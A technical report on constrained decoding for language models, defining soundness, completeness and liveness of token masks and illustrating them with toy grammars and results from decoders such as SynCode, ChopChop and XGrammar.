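# Soundness, completeness and liveness of token masks in constrained decoding

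## Token masks, grammars and lexers

Constrained decoding makes a large language model write in a prescribed format, such as JSON or the syntax of a programming language. An unconstrained model usually gets the format right, but a single missing bracket can break the program that reads the output. Before each step, a constrained decoder works out which continuations the format permits and prevents the model from choosing any others. According to LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, an account by the developers of one such decoder, Microsoft's Guidance library popularised the technique in 2023. OpenAI brought it into the mainstream in August 2024, when it let customers require a model's output to follow a JSON schema, which describes the fields a document must have and their types.

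The guarantees of constrained decoding depend on the token mask, the list of permitted continuations. A faulty mask can allow an invalid continuation, block a valid one, or result in a partial text that has no valid ending.

### From scores to a masked choice

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are fixed strings, mostly words or pieces of words. The set of all its tokens is the model's vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, $\ell(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decoder samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

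The mask acts between the scores and the draw. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write it as a number added to each score: zero if the token is in the allowed set $A$, minus infinity if it is not. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the probabilities become

$$q(v) = \frac{e^{\ell(v)}}{\sum_{w \in A} e^{\ell(w)}} \ \text{ for } v \in A, \qquad q(v) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

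Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the mask blocks the first. The other two rise to 2/3 and 1/3, keeping the same ratio. The model's weights don't change. The mask is a yes or no for each token. The documentation for XGrammar, another widely used decoder, describes it in *Constrained Decoding* as a row of bits as long as the vocabulary.

The decoder must compute a new mask at every step because the permitted continuations depend on the whole text so far. After `{"a":1`, a JSON document may continue with another digit or a closing brace, but not a closing square bracket, since no square bracket is open. After the closing brace, another digit would be an error.

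A decoder can enforce a format without a mask by drawing a token, checking it against the format, and drawing again if the check fails. This gives each token the same probability as masking does, but LLGuidance points out that in the worst case the decoder draws as many times as there are tokens in the vocabulary, while the next model run waits. A mask depends only on the text so far, so a CPU can compute it while the GPU runs the model. If the CPU finishes first, the constraint adds almost no time.

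### Regular expressions, grammars and the parser's stack

Formal language theory treats a format as a set of strings, called a language and written $L$. A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a simple language. For example, `[0-9]+` describes strings of one or more digits. A finite automaton can check whether text matches such a pattern. It has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads characters, and accepts the text if it stops in a state marked as accepting. For `[0-9]+`, two states are enough, one before the first digit and an accepting one after it. Neither state has a transition for letters, so the automaton rejects any text that contains a letter.

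A finite automaton's only memory is its current state, which is too little for brackets nested to any depth. Describing such nesting requires a context-free grammar, a set of rules that each replace a name with a sequence of symbols, which may include the name itself. The rules $S \to [\,S\,]$ and $S \to 1$ generate `1`, `[1]`, `[[1]]` and so on without limit. A parser, which checks text against such a grammar, keeps a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. It adds an entry at each opening bracket and removes one at each closing bracket. An automaton with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

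Under this grammar, the parser is at the same position in the rules after reading `[[1` as after reading `[[[1`, and a closing bracket must come next. The two cases differ only in stack depth, which makes the token `]]]` valid after `[[[1` but invalid after `[[1`.

### Lexer and parser

Most practical parsers read lexemes rather than single characters. A lexer first cuts the text into these lexemes, each of which matches one terminal, a basic category of the grammar such as number, string or comma. Regular expressions define the terminals. In an example from LLGuidance, the lexer turns the line `my_variable = "hello world"` into three lexemes, an identifier, an equals sign and a string, and drops the spaces. The parser then checks only whether the grammar allows those three terminals in that order. In principle, a context-free grammar could describe the text down to single characters. Compiler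 writers in the 1970s separated lexing from parsing because a lexer can use finite automata, which need much less computation than parsers. A decoder that has to do a lot of parsing in a few milliseconds has the same reason to separate them.

Text can often be split into lexemes in more than one way. Many programming languages have both an addition sign `+` and an increment sign `++`, so a lexer could read `++` as one lexeme or two. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe the usual convention, called longest match or "maximal munch", in which the lexer takes the longest stretch of text that fits a terminal, here `++`. In their version, the lexer follows its automaton until the next character has no transition, then checks whether the text read for the current lexeme forms a complete terminal. If it does, the lexer emits that terminal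 and starts a new lexeme with the next character; if not, the text is invalid. The lexer therefore cannot end a number such as `42` until it has read the next character, because another digit would belong to the same number.

The convention can also change which texts count as valid. The Java type `List<List<T>>` ends with two closing angle brackets that the parser needs as separate tokens, but a longest-match lexer reads them as a single `>>`, the right-shift operator. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own decoder. They also mention the unfinished Python text `"""a"`, which a strict reading of the rule would split into an empty string and the string `"a"`. To find that split, a lexer would have to go back over text it had already read, so many lexers, including Python's, report an error instead. A decoder built on such a lexer enforces the language that the lexer and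 grammar define together, which may be smaller than the one in the manual.

### Token misalignment

A model's tokenizer, the component that maps between text and tokens, takes its vocabulary from training on text and has no connection with any particular grammar. Its tokens therefore begin and end in places where lexemes do not. LLGuidance shows how the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models, with a vocabulary of 128,000, cuts up this piece of JSON:

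`{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`

The first of its twelve tokens, `{"`, overlaps two lexemes, covering the opening brace and the first character of the string `"question"`. The third token, `":"`, overlaps three, because it closes one string, supplies the colon and opens the next string. Conversely, the single lexeme `"THE ULTIMATE"` spans six tokens, two of which it shares with neighbouring lexemes.

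Park and colleagues call this token misalignment and regard it as the main source of complexity in building such decoders. A parser can check whether a string may come next, but the decoder must determine whether the token `{"` may come next. It has to run the token's characters through the lexer from wherever the lexer stopped, pass any finished lexemes to the parser, and check what the unfinished piece at the end could become. In `{"`, the unfinished piece is `"`, which can only become a string. A token that ends in `+` leaves two possibilities, and it is valid if either fits the grammar.

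### The exact mask

None of this machinery appears in the definition of the correct answer. Let $x$ be the text so far, $v$ a token and $L$ the language. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of valid tokens as those that keep the text completable, and Hua, Su and colleagues (2026), in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks*, state the same condition with a separate clause for the end token:

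$$v \text{ is allowed after } x \iff \text{there is a string } y \text{ with } x \cdot v \cdot y \in L,$$

$$\text{the end token is allowed after } x \iff x \in L.$$

The dot denotes concatenation, and $y$ may be empty. A viable prefix is a prefix of some string in $L$, so the first line means that $x \cdot v$ must be a viable prefix.

In the condition, $y$ can be any string, but a model can only write sequences of tokens. This makes no difference if every character is also a token, because the model can then write any $y$ one character at a time. Park and colleagues assume that the vocabulary has this property, and LLGuidance describes real vocabularies as containing every single byte.

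The condition does not involve the grammar either. Alpay and Senturk prove that, as a consequence, two grammars for the same language give the same mask after every text. The parser's work can differ, however. In their example, both grammars generate all strings of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time, and a parser can follow it with a constant amount of new bookkeeping per letter. The other joins two shorter strings, and a parser that records every possible derivation must add, at each new letter, a number of entries that grows with the square of the text's length. As long as the engine computes the exact mask, rewriting a grammar without changing its language therefore affects only speed.

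For example, suppose the language contains only two strings, `[1]` and `[11]`, and the vocabulary has six ordinary tokens, `[`, `1`, `11`, `]`, `1]` and `]]`, plus the end token. The exact mask allows an ordinary token only if appending it to the text so far gives a prefix of one of the two strings.

| Text so far | Tokens in the exact mask | Strings they lead to |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | `[` | `[` |
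| `[` | `1`, `11`, `1]` | `[1`, `[11`, `[1]` |
| `[1` | `1`, `]`, `1]` | `[11`, `[1]`, `[11]` |
| `[11` | `]` | `[11]` |
| `[1]` | end token | `[1]`, complete |

The token `11` is valid after `[` but invalid after `[1`, where it would produce `[111`. After `[1` the lexer is in the middle of a number, and three tokens are allowed: `1` lengthens the number, `]` ends it, and `1]` does both, which makes it a misaligned token in the sense above. The token `]]` never appears in the mask. After `[1` its first character is valid but its second is not, so a decoder that checked only the beginning of each token would wrongly allow it. The mask depends only on the text, so it is the same whether the model reached `[11` through the token `11` or through two `1` tokens.

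Exactness concerns which tokens the model may choose, not how likely each choice is. Alpay and Senturk give an example with a language of two strings, `a` and `ba`. Their model starts with `a` 60 per cent of the time and with `b` 40 per cent. Without a mask, it would stop after `a` with probability 0.1, and after `b` it would write the required `a` with probability 0.01 and then stop. If one let the model write freely and kept only the valid texts, `ba` would make up about 6 per cent of them. Under the exact mask it makes up 40 per cent, because the mask allows both first letters and then forces the only valid continuation.

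### Why engines avoid testing every token

The most direct way to apply the definition is to append each token in the vocabulary to the text at every step and check the result with the parser. This is easy with six tokens, but Li and colleagues give vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, 151,000 for the Qwen models and 262,000 for Gemma 3. There is also little time for the checks. Hua and colleagues measured between 15 and 61 milliseconds per output token for four unconstrained models on one GPU, and LLGuidance gives a practical time limit of 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per mask, depending on the model's speed, the number of CPU cores and how many requests the server handles at once. Park and colleagues timed Outlines, a decoder whose grammar module checked each token during decoding, on grammars for Go, Java and Python. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, it took about 13 seconds per output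 token, or about a tenth of a millisecond per check.

Engines therefore try to share results between tokens or compute them in advance. If the text so far cannot continue with `1e`, it cannot continue with `1e1` or `1e2` either, so llguidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree of shared prefixes and can skip the whole branch without making the mask wrong. Computing masks in advance is harder because the parser's stack can take unlimited forms, so no engine can store a mask for every stack (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *XGrammar*). An engine can still decide many tokens in advance from the parser's position alone, but it must leave until run time those whose validity depends on what is deeper in the stack. Deciding one of those early saves a little time but makes the mask wrong for some texts.

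## What soundness, completeness and liveness require of a mask

An engine's mask can depart from the exact mask by admitting a token that the exact mask blocks, or by blocking one that it admits. Let $M(x)$ be the set of tokens that the engine's mask admits after the text $x$, and $E(x)$ the set in the exact mask. Either set may contain the end token. Soundness and completeness compare the two sets at every viable prefix $x$:

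$$\text{sound: } M(x) \subseteq E(x), \qquad \text{complete: } E(x) \subseteq M(x).$$

A sound mask admits only tokens that leave the text completable, and admits the end token only after a complete string. A complete mask admits every token that leaves the text completable, and always admits the end token after a complete string. Admitting an invalid token is a false acceptance, and blocking a valid one is a false rejection.

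Liveness concerns whole runs. A text is reachable if the decoder can arrive at it from the empty text by drawing only admitted tokens. The mask is live if every reachable text can be extended, by zero or more admitted tokens, to a complete string after which the mask admits the end token. The decoder is stranded if it reaches a text that cannot be extended this way.

### How each property fails

The toy language from the previous section contains only `[1]` and `[11]`, and its vocabulary has the tokens `[`, `1`, `11`, `]`, `1]` and `]]` plus the end token. Suppose an engine handles the end token correctly but checks only the first byte of every other token. After `[1`, the next byte may be `1` or `]`, so the mask admits `11` and the text can become `[111`. No string in the language starts with `[111`, so the next mask is empty and the decoder cannot continue. This mask is complete, because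 a valid token always has a valid first byte, but it is neither sound nor live.

If only soundness fails, the error must be at the end token. For example, adding the end token to the exact mask after `[1` lets the decoder stop with the invalid output `[1`. If the decoder keeps running, it can still reach `[1]` or `[11]`.

Only completeness fails if an engine avoids token misalignment by blocking every token that crosses a boundary between lexemes. Such an engine blocks `1]`, which contains a digit and a closing bracket. The model can still write both strings, as `[`, `1`, `]` and as `[`, `11`, `]`. The mask is therefore complete over strings, meaning that it admits at least one spelling of every string in the language. Completeness over token sequences would require it to admit every spelling, but it admits only three of the five spellings of these two strings that the exact mask admits.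 If every byte is a token, completeness as defined above is the same as completeness over token sequences, because whenever a mask blocks a valid token $v$ after $x$, some string $x \cdot v \cdot y$ loses the spelling that uses $v$ at that point.

The lost spellings matter because the model assigns probabilities to tokens. Suppose that after `[1` the model gives `1]` a probability of 0.6, `]` 0.3 and `1` 0.1. Under the exact mask, the output is `[11]` with probability 0.7, since both `1]` and `1` lead there. If the mask blocks `1]`, the probability of `[1]` rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and that of `[11]` falls to 0.25. Every output is still valid, but the most likely one is now `[1]` instead of `[11]`.

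Liveness can fail even when the mask is exact. If only `]` is removed from the vocabulary, the text `[11` is still a viable prefix, because the string `]` completes it. The exact mask therefore allows the model to write `[` and then `11`. The text is then incomplete, but no remaining token can follow, so the mask is empty. The remaining tokens can still spell `[1]` as `[`, `1]` and `[11]` as `[`, `1`, `1]`. The exact mask allows `11` anyway, because it is defined over strings and doesn't check whether the remaining tokens can spell a completion.

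| Mask for the toy language | Sound | Complete | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mask | yes | yes | yes |
| Checks only the first byte of each token | no | yes | no |
| Exact mask plus the end token after `[1` | no | yes | yes |
| Refuses tokens that cross a lexeme boundary | yes | no | yes |
| Exact mask, with `]` missing from the vocabulary | yes | yes | no |
| Blocks everything | yes | no | no |
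| Allows only `[`, `1`, `]` and then the end token | yes | no | yes |

The last two rows show that soundness alone guarantees little. A mask that blocks every token makes no false acceptances, but it also prevents any output. A mask that forces one fixed valid string is sound and live, but the model has no influence on the output.

### How the properties depend on one another

An exact mask is live if the language $L$ is not empty and every byte is a token. The empty text is then a viable prefix, and because the mask is sound, every reachable text is viable too. So for any reachable text $x$, there is a string $y$ such that $x \cdot y \in L$. The decoder can write $y$ one byte at a time. Each text along the way is a prefix of $x \cdot y$ and therefore viable, so the mask admits each byte, and after the last byte it admits the end token.

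This proof uses completeness only for single-byte tokens and the end token. A sound mask can therefore block any number of longer tokens and remain live, so the mask that blocks boundary-crossing tokens never leaves the decoder stuck.

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption about the vocabulary for a decoder that makes models write well-typed TypeScript. So does *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a framework that constrains what programs mean as well as their syntax. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (Rath, 2026) proves that its decoder can spell every valid program and notes that the proof fails if the tokenizer lacks a character the grammar needs.

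If a mask falsely accepts an ordinary token at a text the decoder can reach, the mask is not live. The decoder can only add to the text, so once a token makes the text impossible to complete, no later token can repair it. A live mask is therefore sound at every reachable text, except perhaps in its treatment of the end token.

If the engine checks the end token exactly, every finished output is valid, whatever the earlier masks admitted. Alpay and Senturk prove that every output which ends under the exact mask belongs to the language, and this conclusion requires the mask to be exact only for the end token. Nagy and colleagues state explicitly that their decoder's outputs are valid even when its test of partial texts is unsound, because it returns a string only if the whole string passes the constraint. False acceptances instead cause stranded runs, or extra work if the decoder can backtrack.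 Checking only for invalid finished outputs would therefore not reveal the fault in the mask that checks first bytes.

Intersecting exact masks can also cause false acceptances. Suppose an output must belong to both the toy language and a second language, which contains `[1]` and `[111]`. Only `[1]` is in both. After `[1`, both masks admit the token `1`, because `[11` begins a string in each language. After `[11`, the toy language requires `]` and the second language requires `1`, so no token is in both masks. The intersection blocks nothing that the combined constraint allows, but it can leave the decoder with no allowed token, because a text may have a completion in each language and none that is in both.

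Rath met this problem with MLIR, a family of languages used inside compilers for machine-learning models, where a program must define a name before using it. One version of his decoder allowed only tokens that both fit the grammar and could spell a name already defined. In a test with ten prompts, only 20 per cent of runs produced a program that parsed, and the rest hit the token limit. He attributes this to the intersection of the two sets of tokens, which can become empty once the decoder has drawn a token that leaves a partial name no defined name can complete. He suggests letting the decoder backtrack past that token. The mechanism is the same as in the toy example, though ten prompts give only a rough estimate of how often it occurs.

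### Grades of liveness

The weakest guarantee is that the mask is never empty. This ensures that the decoder can always draw a token, but not that it can finish. If the first-byte mask also admitted `1` whenever the text begins with `[111`, the mask after `[111` would no longer be empty, but the decoder still couldn't finish because it could only add more digits.

Liveness as defined here requires a reachable valid end. Mündler and colleagues state the same requirement for automata and call it the prefix property. Let $\gamma(I, s)$ be the set of states that an automaton can be in after reading the string $s$ from its initial states $I$, and $F$ the set of accepting states. The property holds if

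$$\text{for every } s \text{ and every } q \in \gamma(I, s) \text{ there is an } s' \text{ with } \gamma(q, s') \cap F \neq \emptyset.$$

They prove that, for an automaton with this property, the strings that lead to at least one state are exactly the viable prefixes of its language. An engine can then test a token by running its characters through the automaton and checking that some state remains. Without the property, a remaining state may be a dead end, so the test accepts every viable prefix but may also accept other strings. For terminals given by regular expressions, Mündler and colleagues ensure the property by deleting every state from which no accepting state is reachable. Alpay and Senturk apply the same idea to pushdown automata, counting a combination of state and stack only if some further text leads from it to acceptance. Both definitions are in terms of characters, so they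 apply to a decoder only if its tokens can spell the text in question.

The exact mask may allow a token even when every possible completion $y$ would exceed the decoder's length limit, because its definition puts no bound on the length of $y$. Consider the nested language from the previous section, with the strings `1`, `[1]`, `[[1]]` and so on, and suppose each token is a single character. After $n$ opening brackets, the decoder needs at least $n + 1$ more tokens, one for the digit and $n$ for the closing brackets. With a limit of 100 ordinary tokens, a decoder that has opened 50 brackets can no longer finish, though the exact mask allowed all 50. To guarantee an end within the limit, a mask must also check that the shortest completion fits in the tokens left.

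Whether a run ends also depends on the model. In the nested language, the exact mask allows another opening bracket after any number of them, so a decoder that always picks the highest-scoring token will never finish if the model always scores that bracket highest. With random sampling, if the model gives the digit a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the chance of $n$ opening brackets in a row is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the run ends with probability one, though the text may be very long. In the toy language, a live mask forces the run to end, because every token adds at least one character and no viable prefix is longer than four characters.

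Nagy and colleagues saw models fail to end programs that still had valid endings. For example, if a program declares a variable as constant and the model later tries to change it, the type constraint blocks the assignment. They report that models typically cannot recover from such a conflict. At best the model continues with whitespace or comments, and at worst it writes deeply nested arithmetic that slows the checker until the run times out.

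### Conflicting names

Authors disagree about which property to call soundness. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *SynCode*, describe a decoder that looks up valid tokens in precomputed tables. They call it sound because it retains every valid token and, under certain conditions, complete because it rejects every invalid one. Nagy and colleagues use the words the other way round. They call a monitor, the procedure that tests whether a partial text is completable, sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix. Both conventions can be defended, because a procedure is usually called sound if its positive verdicts are correct, and either verdict can be treated as the positive one. Soundness rules out false acceptances if the positive verdict is "this token is valid", and false rejections if it is "this token is invalid". This report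 follows Nagy and colleagues.

Some papers also use "sound" to describe things other than masks. Nagy and colleagues call a whole decoding procedure sound if every string it returns satisfies the constraint. Alpay and Senturk use "soundness" for similar theorems about finished outputs, as does Rath. A decoder can be sound in this sense even if its masks are unsound, as the first-byte example shows.

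Work on JSON uses its own terms. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), a benchmark of constrained decoders on JSON schemas, calls a decoder under-constrained if it allows documents that the schema forbids and over-constrained if it rejects documents that the schema permits. Picard, in *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, an article for .txt, which sells a decoding engine, counts the same two kinds of error for single tokens and calls them false acceptances and false rejections. In his example of a false acceptance, a schema asks for a date, which must contain hyphens, and an engine admits a slash after `"2026`. The company's *JSON Schema Structured Generation Comparison* (2026) labels an engine's support for a schema keyword "Unsound" if any test case fails. The tests include documents that should pass and documents that should not, so the label can refer to either kind of error.

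| Source | Its term | Meaning | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugare and colleagues | sound | The mask keeps every valid token | complete |
| Ugare and colleagues | complete | The mask rejects every invalid token | sound |
| Nagy and colleagues | sound monitor | Every prefix it accepts is completable | sound |
| Nagy and colleagues | complete monitor | It accepts every completable prefix | complete |
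| Nagy and colleagues | complete decoding | Every valid string has a non-zero chance of coming out | complete over strings |
| Mündler and colleagues | prefix property | Every reachable state leads to an accepting state | live, over characters |
| *JSONSchemaBench* | under-constrained | The decoder allows documents that the schema forbids | unsound for the schema |
| *JSONSchemaBench* | over-constrained | The decoder rejects documents that the schema permits | incomplete for the schema |
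| Picard | false acceptance, under-constraining | The engine admits a token that leads to an invalid document | error against soundness |
| Picard | false rejection, over-constraining | The engine blocks a token that could lead to a valid document | error against completeness |
| .txt | Unsound | At least one test fails, in either direction | unsound or incomplete |

### Correct for the grammar, correct for the specification

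*JSONSchemaBench* and Picard evaluate an engine against the user's schema, whereas most proofs about masks use a grammar as the standard. The engine has to compile the schema into a grammar or something similar, and that step can introduce errors. Let $S$ be the set of strings that the user's specification allows and $L(G)$ the language of the compiled grammar. If $L(G) \subseteq S$, every viable prefix of the grammar is also a viable prefix of the specification, so a mask that is exact for the grammar is sound for the specification. If $S \subseteq L(G)$, the same mask is complete for the specification. If neither set contains the other, the mask may be both unsound and incomplete.

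A grammar that is too wide can let the decoder finish a document that breaks the specification. Suppose the user wants the toy language, but the compiled grammar allows any number of `1`s between the brackets. The exact mask for that grammar admits `11` after `[1`, as the first-byte mask did. The first-byte mask left the decoder stranded at that point, but here the decoder can continue to `[111]`, which the grammar treats as complete, and stop. An exact check of the end token does not prevent this, because the engine checks against the grammar.

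A grammar that is too narrow makes some valid documents impossible to write. The outputs don't show this, because every document produced is valid and every run can finish. Picard calls such errors silent, because they can lower a model's accuracy without producing an invalid document.

Engines sometimes narrow the language on purpose. Picard notes that the standard for email addresses permits comments inside them, but engines accept only the ordinary forms users are likely to want. According to the documentation for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, its LLGuidance support keeps an object's properties in the order the schema defines, although JSON Schema accepts any order. Other engines widen the language. Picard, whose company makes a competing engine, reports that XGrammar tends to compile some constraints it does not support, rather than refuse the schema, and then leaves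 them unenforced.

For programming languages, the gap between grammar and specification is large. Mündler and colleagues found that only 6 per cent of compilation errors in TypeScript written by the models they tested were syntax errors. The other 94 per cent were failed type checks, which a syntax mask cannot prevent. Rath's masks, built from a grammar of MLIR operations, made 96 to 99 per cent of a small model's outputs parse. But on a set of 200 prompts, the compiler's verifier accepted only 89 of the programs. Rath then added a check that each name was defined, which wrongly rejected 3 of those 89 because it could not follow operations that ran over several lines.

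Nagy and colleagues encountered both errors in one experiment. They gave three models 72 TypeScript tasks at five settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Without constraints, 781 of the 1,080 runs ended in a program that compiled. With a mask for syntax alone, 651 did. They attribute the drop to their grammar, which blocked programs that would have compiled because it covered only a small part of TypeScript, and still let ill-typed programs through because it had no type rules. The drop therefore does not show that syntax masks harm models in general.

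### When no exact mask is computable

Given enough time, an engine can compute the exact mask for a context-free grammar. This may be impossible for richer constraints, because testing whether a partial text can be completed can be much harder than testing a finished one. Suppose each valid text consists of a program, the sign `#` and a complete record of a run in which the program halts. An engine can check a finished text by replaying the record. But `#` is a valid token after a program only if the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. Nagy and colleagues note that the same difficulty affects constraints on programs in general, since no procedure can always decide whether an unfinished program has a valid completion, even where each finished program can be checked.

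ChopChop takes a grammar and a pruner from the user. The pruner is a function that removes programs that violate the constraint from a set of programs. At each step, ChopChop builds a finite description of every program that begins with the current text, applies the pruner, and checks whether any programs are left. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the token `+` would fix 2 as one of the numbers, so the pruner would remove every program and ChopChop blocks the token. ChopChop allows the token `2`, since the text could still become `1+221`.

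Here the pruner happens to be exact. For type safety, Nagy and colleagues report that no sound and complete check exists. One obstacle is a call to a function that the model has not finished writing. The function could still have any of infinitely many types, each requiring a different argument type. Their pruner leaves the argument unchecked until the function is complete, so it over-approximates, keeping every well-typed program and possibly some ill-typed ones. Because models write from left to right, the function is normally complete before its argument begins, so Nagy and colleagues expect the over-approximation to be fairly tight in practice.

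This design gives up soundness of the intermediate checks and keeps completeness. A final check ensures that finished outputs satisfy the constraint, and if the decoder reaches a dead end, it goes back a token and tries another. False acceptances therefore slow decoding, and the run fails if time runs out.

In return, Nagy and colleagues can prove a guarantee that they call completeness up to a decoding strategy, under which every valid output that the unconstrained decoder can produce remains possible, with at least the same probability. The guarantee is limited to these outputs because common strategies already prevent a model from writing some valid strings. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. They prove that, with a complete monitor, the guarantee holds for top-k and top-p sampling. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose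 probabilities add up to more than a threshold $p$. In top-k sampling, any token that replaces a blocked one is no more probable than the token it replaces, so the share of each remaining valid token cannot fall. The guarantee does not extend to deterministic beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts. Discarding one of them makes room for another that the search would otherwise have ignored, and that one may lead to a different solution.

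Mündler and colleagues gave up completeness instead. Suppose a program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but the function `parseInt` expects a string. Their decoder searches for a chain of operations that turns a number into a string. It finds `.toString()` and admits that continuation, but it rejects closing the call with the number unchanged. The chains can be endless, so the search skips complicated types so that it terminates. It reports success only when a chain exists, but it may miss one and block a well-typed program.

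A sound mask can still block every next token, so soundness alone would not keep such a decoder from getting stuck. Mündler and colleagues avoid this by building an automaton that has the prefix property and accepts only a subset of the well-typed programs. The mask is exact for that subset, so it is live by the proof above, and it is also sound for the full language.

Nagy and colleagues compared the two designs on their 72 TypeScript tasks. Programs compiled in 932 of the 1,080 runs with ChopChop and in 1,035 with the decoder of Mündler and colleagues, compared with 781 without constraints. The comparison does not show which property is better to give up, because the two decoders support different parts of TypeScript. Nagy and colleagues attribute the difference to ChopChop's smaller fragment of the language, since models tried to write code outside it more often at high temperatures.

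A designer can also replace the specification with a narrower one that can be checked exactly. In another application of ChopChop, the model has to rewrite a program without changing what it computes. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so Nagy and colleagues supply a list of rewriting rules, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, and accept only programs that the rules derive from the original within a fixed budget. The check is sound and complete for that set, but it rejects some equivalent programs because the rules do not capture every equivalence. Nagy and colleagues examined 600 programs that models had written without the equivalence constraint and found 8 that could be considered equivalent although the rules did not prove it.

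## Proofs for masks computed with a lexer and a parser

Even when an exact mask is computable, an engine has only milliseconds to compute it. SynCode, a decoder by Ugare and colleagues, saves time by building a table in advance that lists which tokens fit which terminals. At run time, a parser finds the terminals that may follow the text, and SynCode looks up the tokens that fit them. Ugare and colleagues prove how far the resulting mask can differ from the exact one.

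### From text to mask in SynCode

SynCode's example grammar describes arithmetic expressions with whole and decimal numbers, the usual operators, brackets and functions such as `math_sqrt`. Suppose the model has written `math_sqrt(3) * (2`. The lexer splits this into seven lexemes, and only the last can still change, because adding `7` would make it `27` and adding `.5` would make it the decimal `2.5`. SynCode therefore splits the text into a fixed part, `math_sqrt(3) * (`, and a remainder, `2`. If the text ended in `2.`, which is not yet a number of either kind, the remainder would be `2.`.

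SynCode uses the parser's state after the fixed part to derive accept sequences, which are sequences of terminals that the grammar allows next. They include the terminal that the remainder may belong to. If int stands for a whole number, add for a plus sign and rpar for a closing bracket, then {int, add} and {int, rpar} are both accept sequences here.

SynCode then has to decide whether the remainder $r$ followed by a token $t$ fits an accept sequence. Let $\rho$ be the regular expression that joins the patterns of the sequence's terminals, and $L(\rho)$ the strings it describes. Ugare and colleagues say that a string $w$ partially matches $\rho$ if

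$$w \cdot w' \in L(\rho) \text{ for some } w', \quad \text{or} \quad w = w_1 \cdot w_2 \text{ with } w_1 \in L(\rho) \text{ and } w_2 \text{ not empty.}$$

In the first case, $w$ is a full match or the beginning of one. In the second, a full match ends before $w$ does, and SynCode accepts any leftover text $w_2$ because it has not computed what may follow the last terminal of the sequence.

Whether a token passes depends only on the state that the first terminal's automaton reaches after reading the remainder, and on the other terminals in the sequence. SynCode can therefore store a mask for every automaton state and every terminal sequence of a given length before the model runs. At each step, for each accept sequence, it runs the remainder through the first terminal's automaton and looks up the mask for the resulting state and the other terminals. The final mask is the union of these masks.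 Ugare and colleagues counted fewer than ten accept sequences per step on average, and a GPU can combine that many masks quickly.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Let $M_d(x)$ be the mask that SynCode computes after the text $x$ from all accept sequences of $d$ terminals, and $E(x)$ the exact mask, leaving the end token aside. The theorems are:

$$\text{Theorem 1: } E(x) \subseteq M_d(x) \text{ for every } d \geq 1,$$

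$$\text{Theorem 2: } M_d(x) = E(x) \text{ if } d \text{ exceeds the length of every token.}$$

Theorem 1 establishes completeness, which Ugare and colleagues call soundness. If a token is valid, some complete string continues it, and the first $d$ terminals of that string after the fixed part form an accept sequence. The remainder followed by the token either ends within those terminals or runs past them, and the partial match covers both cases.

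Theorem 2 states that the mask is also sound if the sequences are long enough. Every terminal takes up at least one character, so a token of $n$ characters can reach at most $n$ terminals beyond the one that holds the remainder. With $n + 1$ terminals in the sequence, no text can be left over, and the mask allows only tokens that begin a full match. Ugare and colleagues also prove that lengthening the sequences never adds a token to the mask. Under the assumptions of the proofs, shorter sequences can therefore cause false acceptances but no false rejections.

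Both statements need care where a text has a definite end. After `{"a":1`, a closing brace completes the JSON document, and no terminal can follow it. If $d$ is 4, no accept sequence contains that brace, so the mask would block it. Adding the shorter sequence of a number and a brace makes the mask allow the brace, but the mask then also allows the invalid token `}}`, since its second brace is leftover text. Treating the end of the text as a separate terminal, a common device in parser theory, solves both problems. Arithmetic expressions don't need this because an operator can always follow.

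### The extra closing bracket

After `math_sqrt(3) * (2`, only one bracket is open, so the token `))` is invalid. A mask computed from sequences of two terminals still allows it, because the tested string `2))` begins with `2)`, which fully matches {int, rpar}, and the last bracket is leftover text. Sequences of three terminals exclude the token. The grammar requires an operator once the only open bracket has closed, so every sequence that begins with int and rpar continues with an operator such as add, and none matches `2))`.

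The same reasoning gives the following results for other tokens at this point.

| Token | End of the text | Valid | One terminal | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `7` | `(27` | yes | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| `)*(` | `(2)*(` | yes | admits | admits | admits | admits |
| `(` | `(2(` | no | admits | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| `))` | `(2))` | no | admits | admits | blocks | blocks |
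| `)*)` | `(2)*)` | no | admits | admits | admits | blocks |

With one terminal, the mask here allows every token in the vocabulary, because the remainder `2` is already a full match for int. This mask still satisfies Theorem 1, so completeness alone does not guarantee that a mask rules out any tokens.

SynCode uses two terminals when it assumes that the last lexeme keeps its type, and one when it assumes that the type changes. The one-terminal case allows more invalid tokens. Since `2` might become a decimal, the mask allows any token that begins with `.5`, including `.5(`. Real vocabularies contain tokens that span even more terminals. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (Koo, Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of `==""){`, a token of four lexemes in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma models. After a variable name, a two-terminal sequence checks only the first of the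 four.

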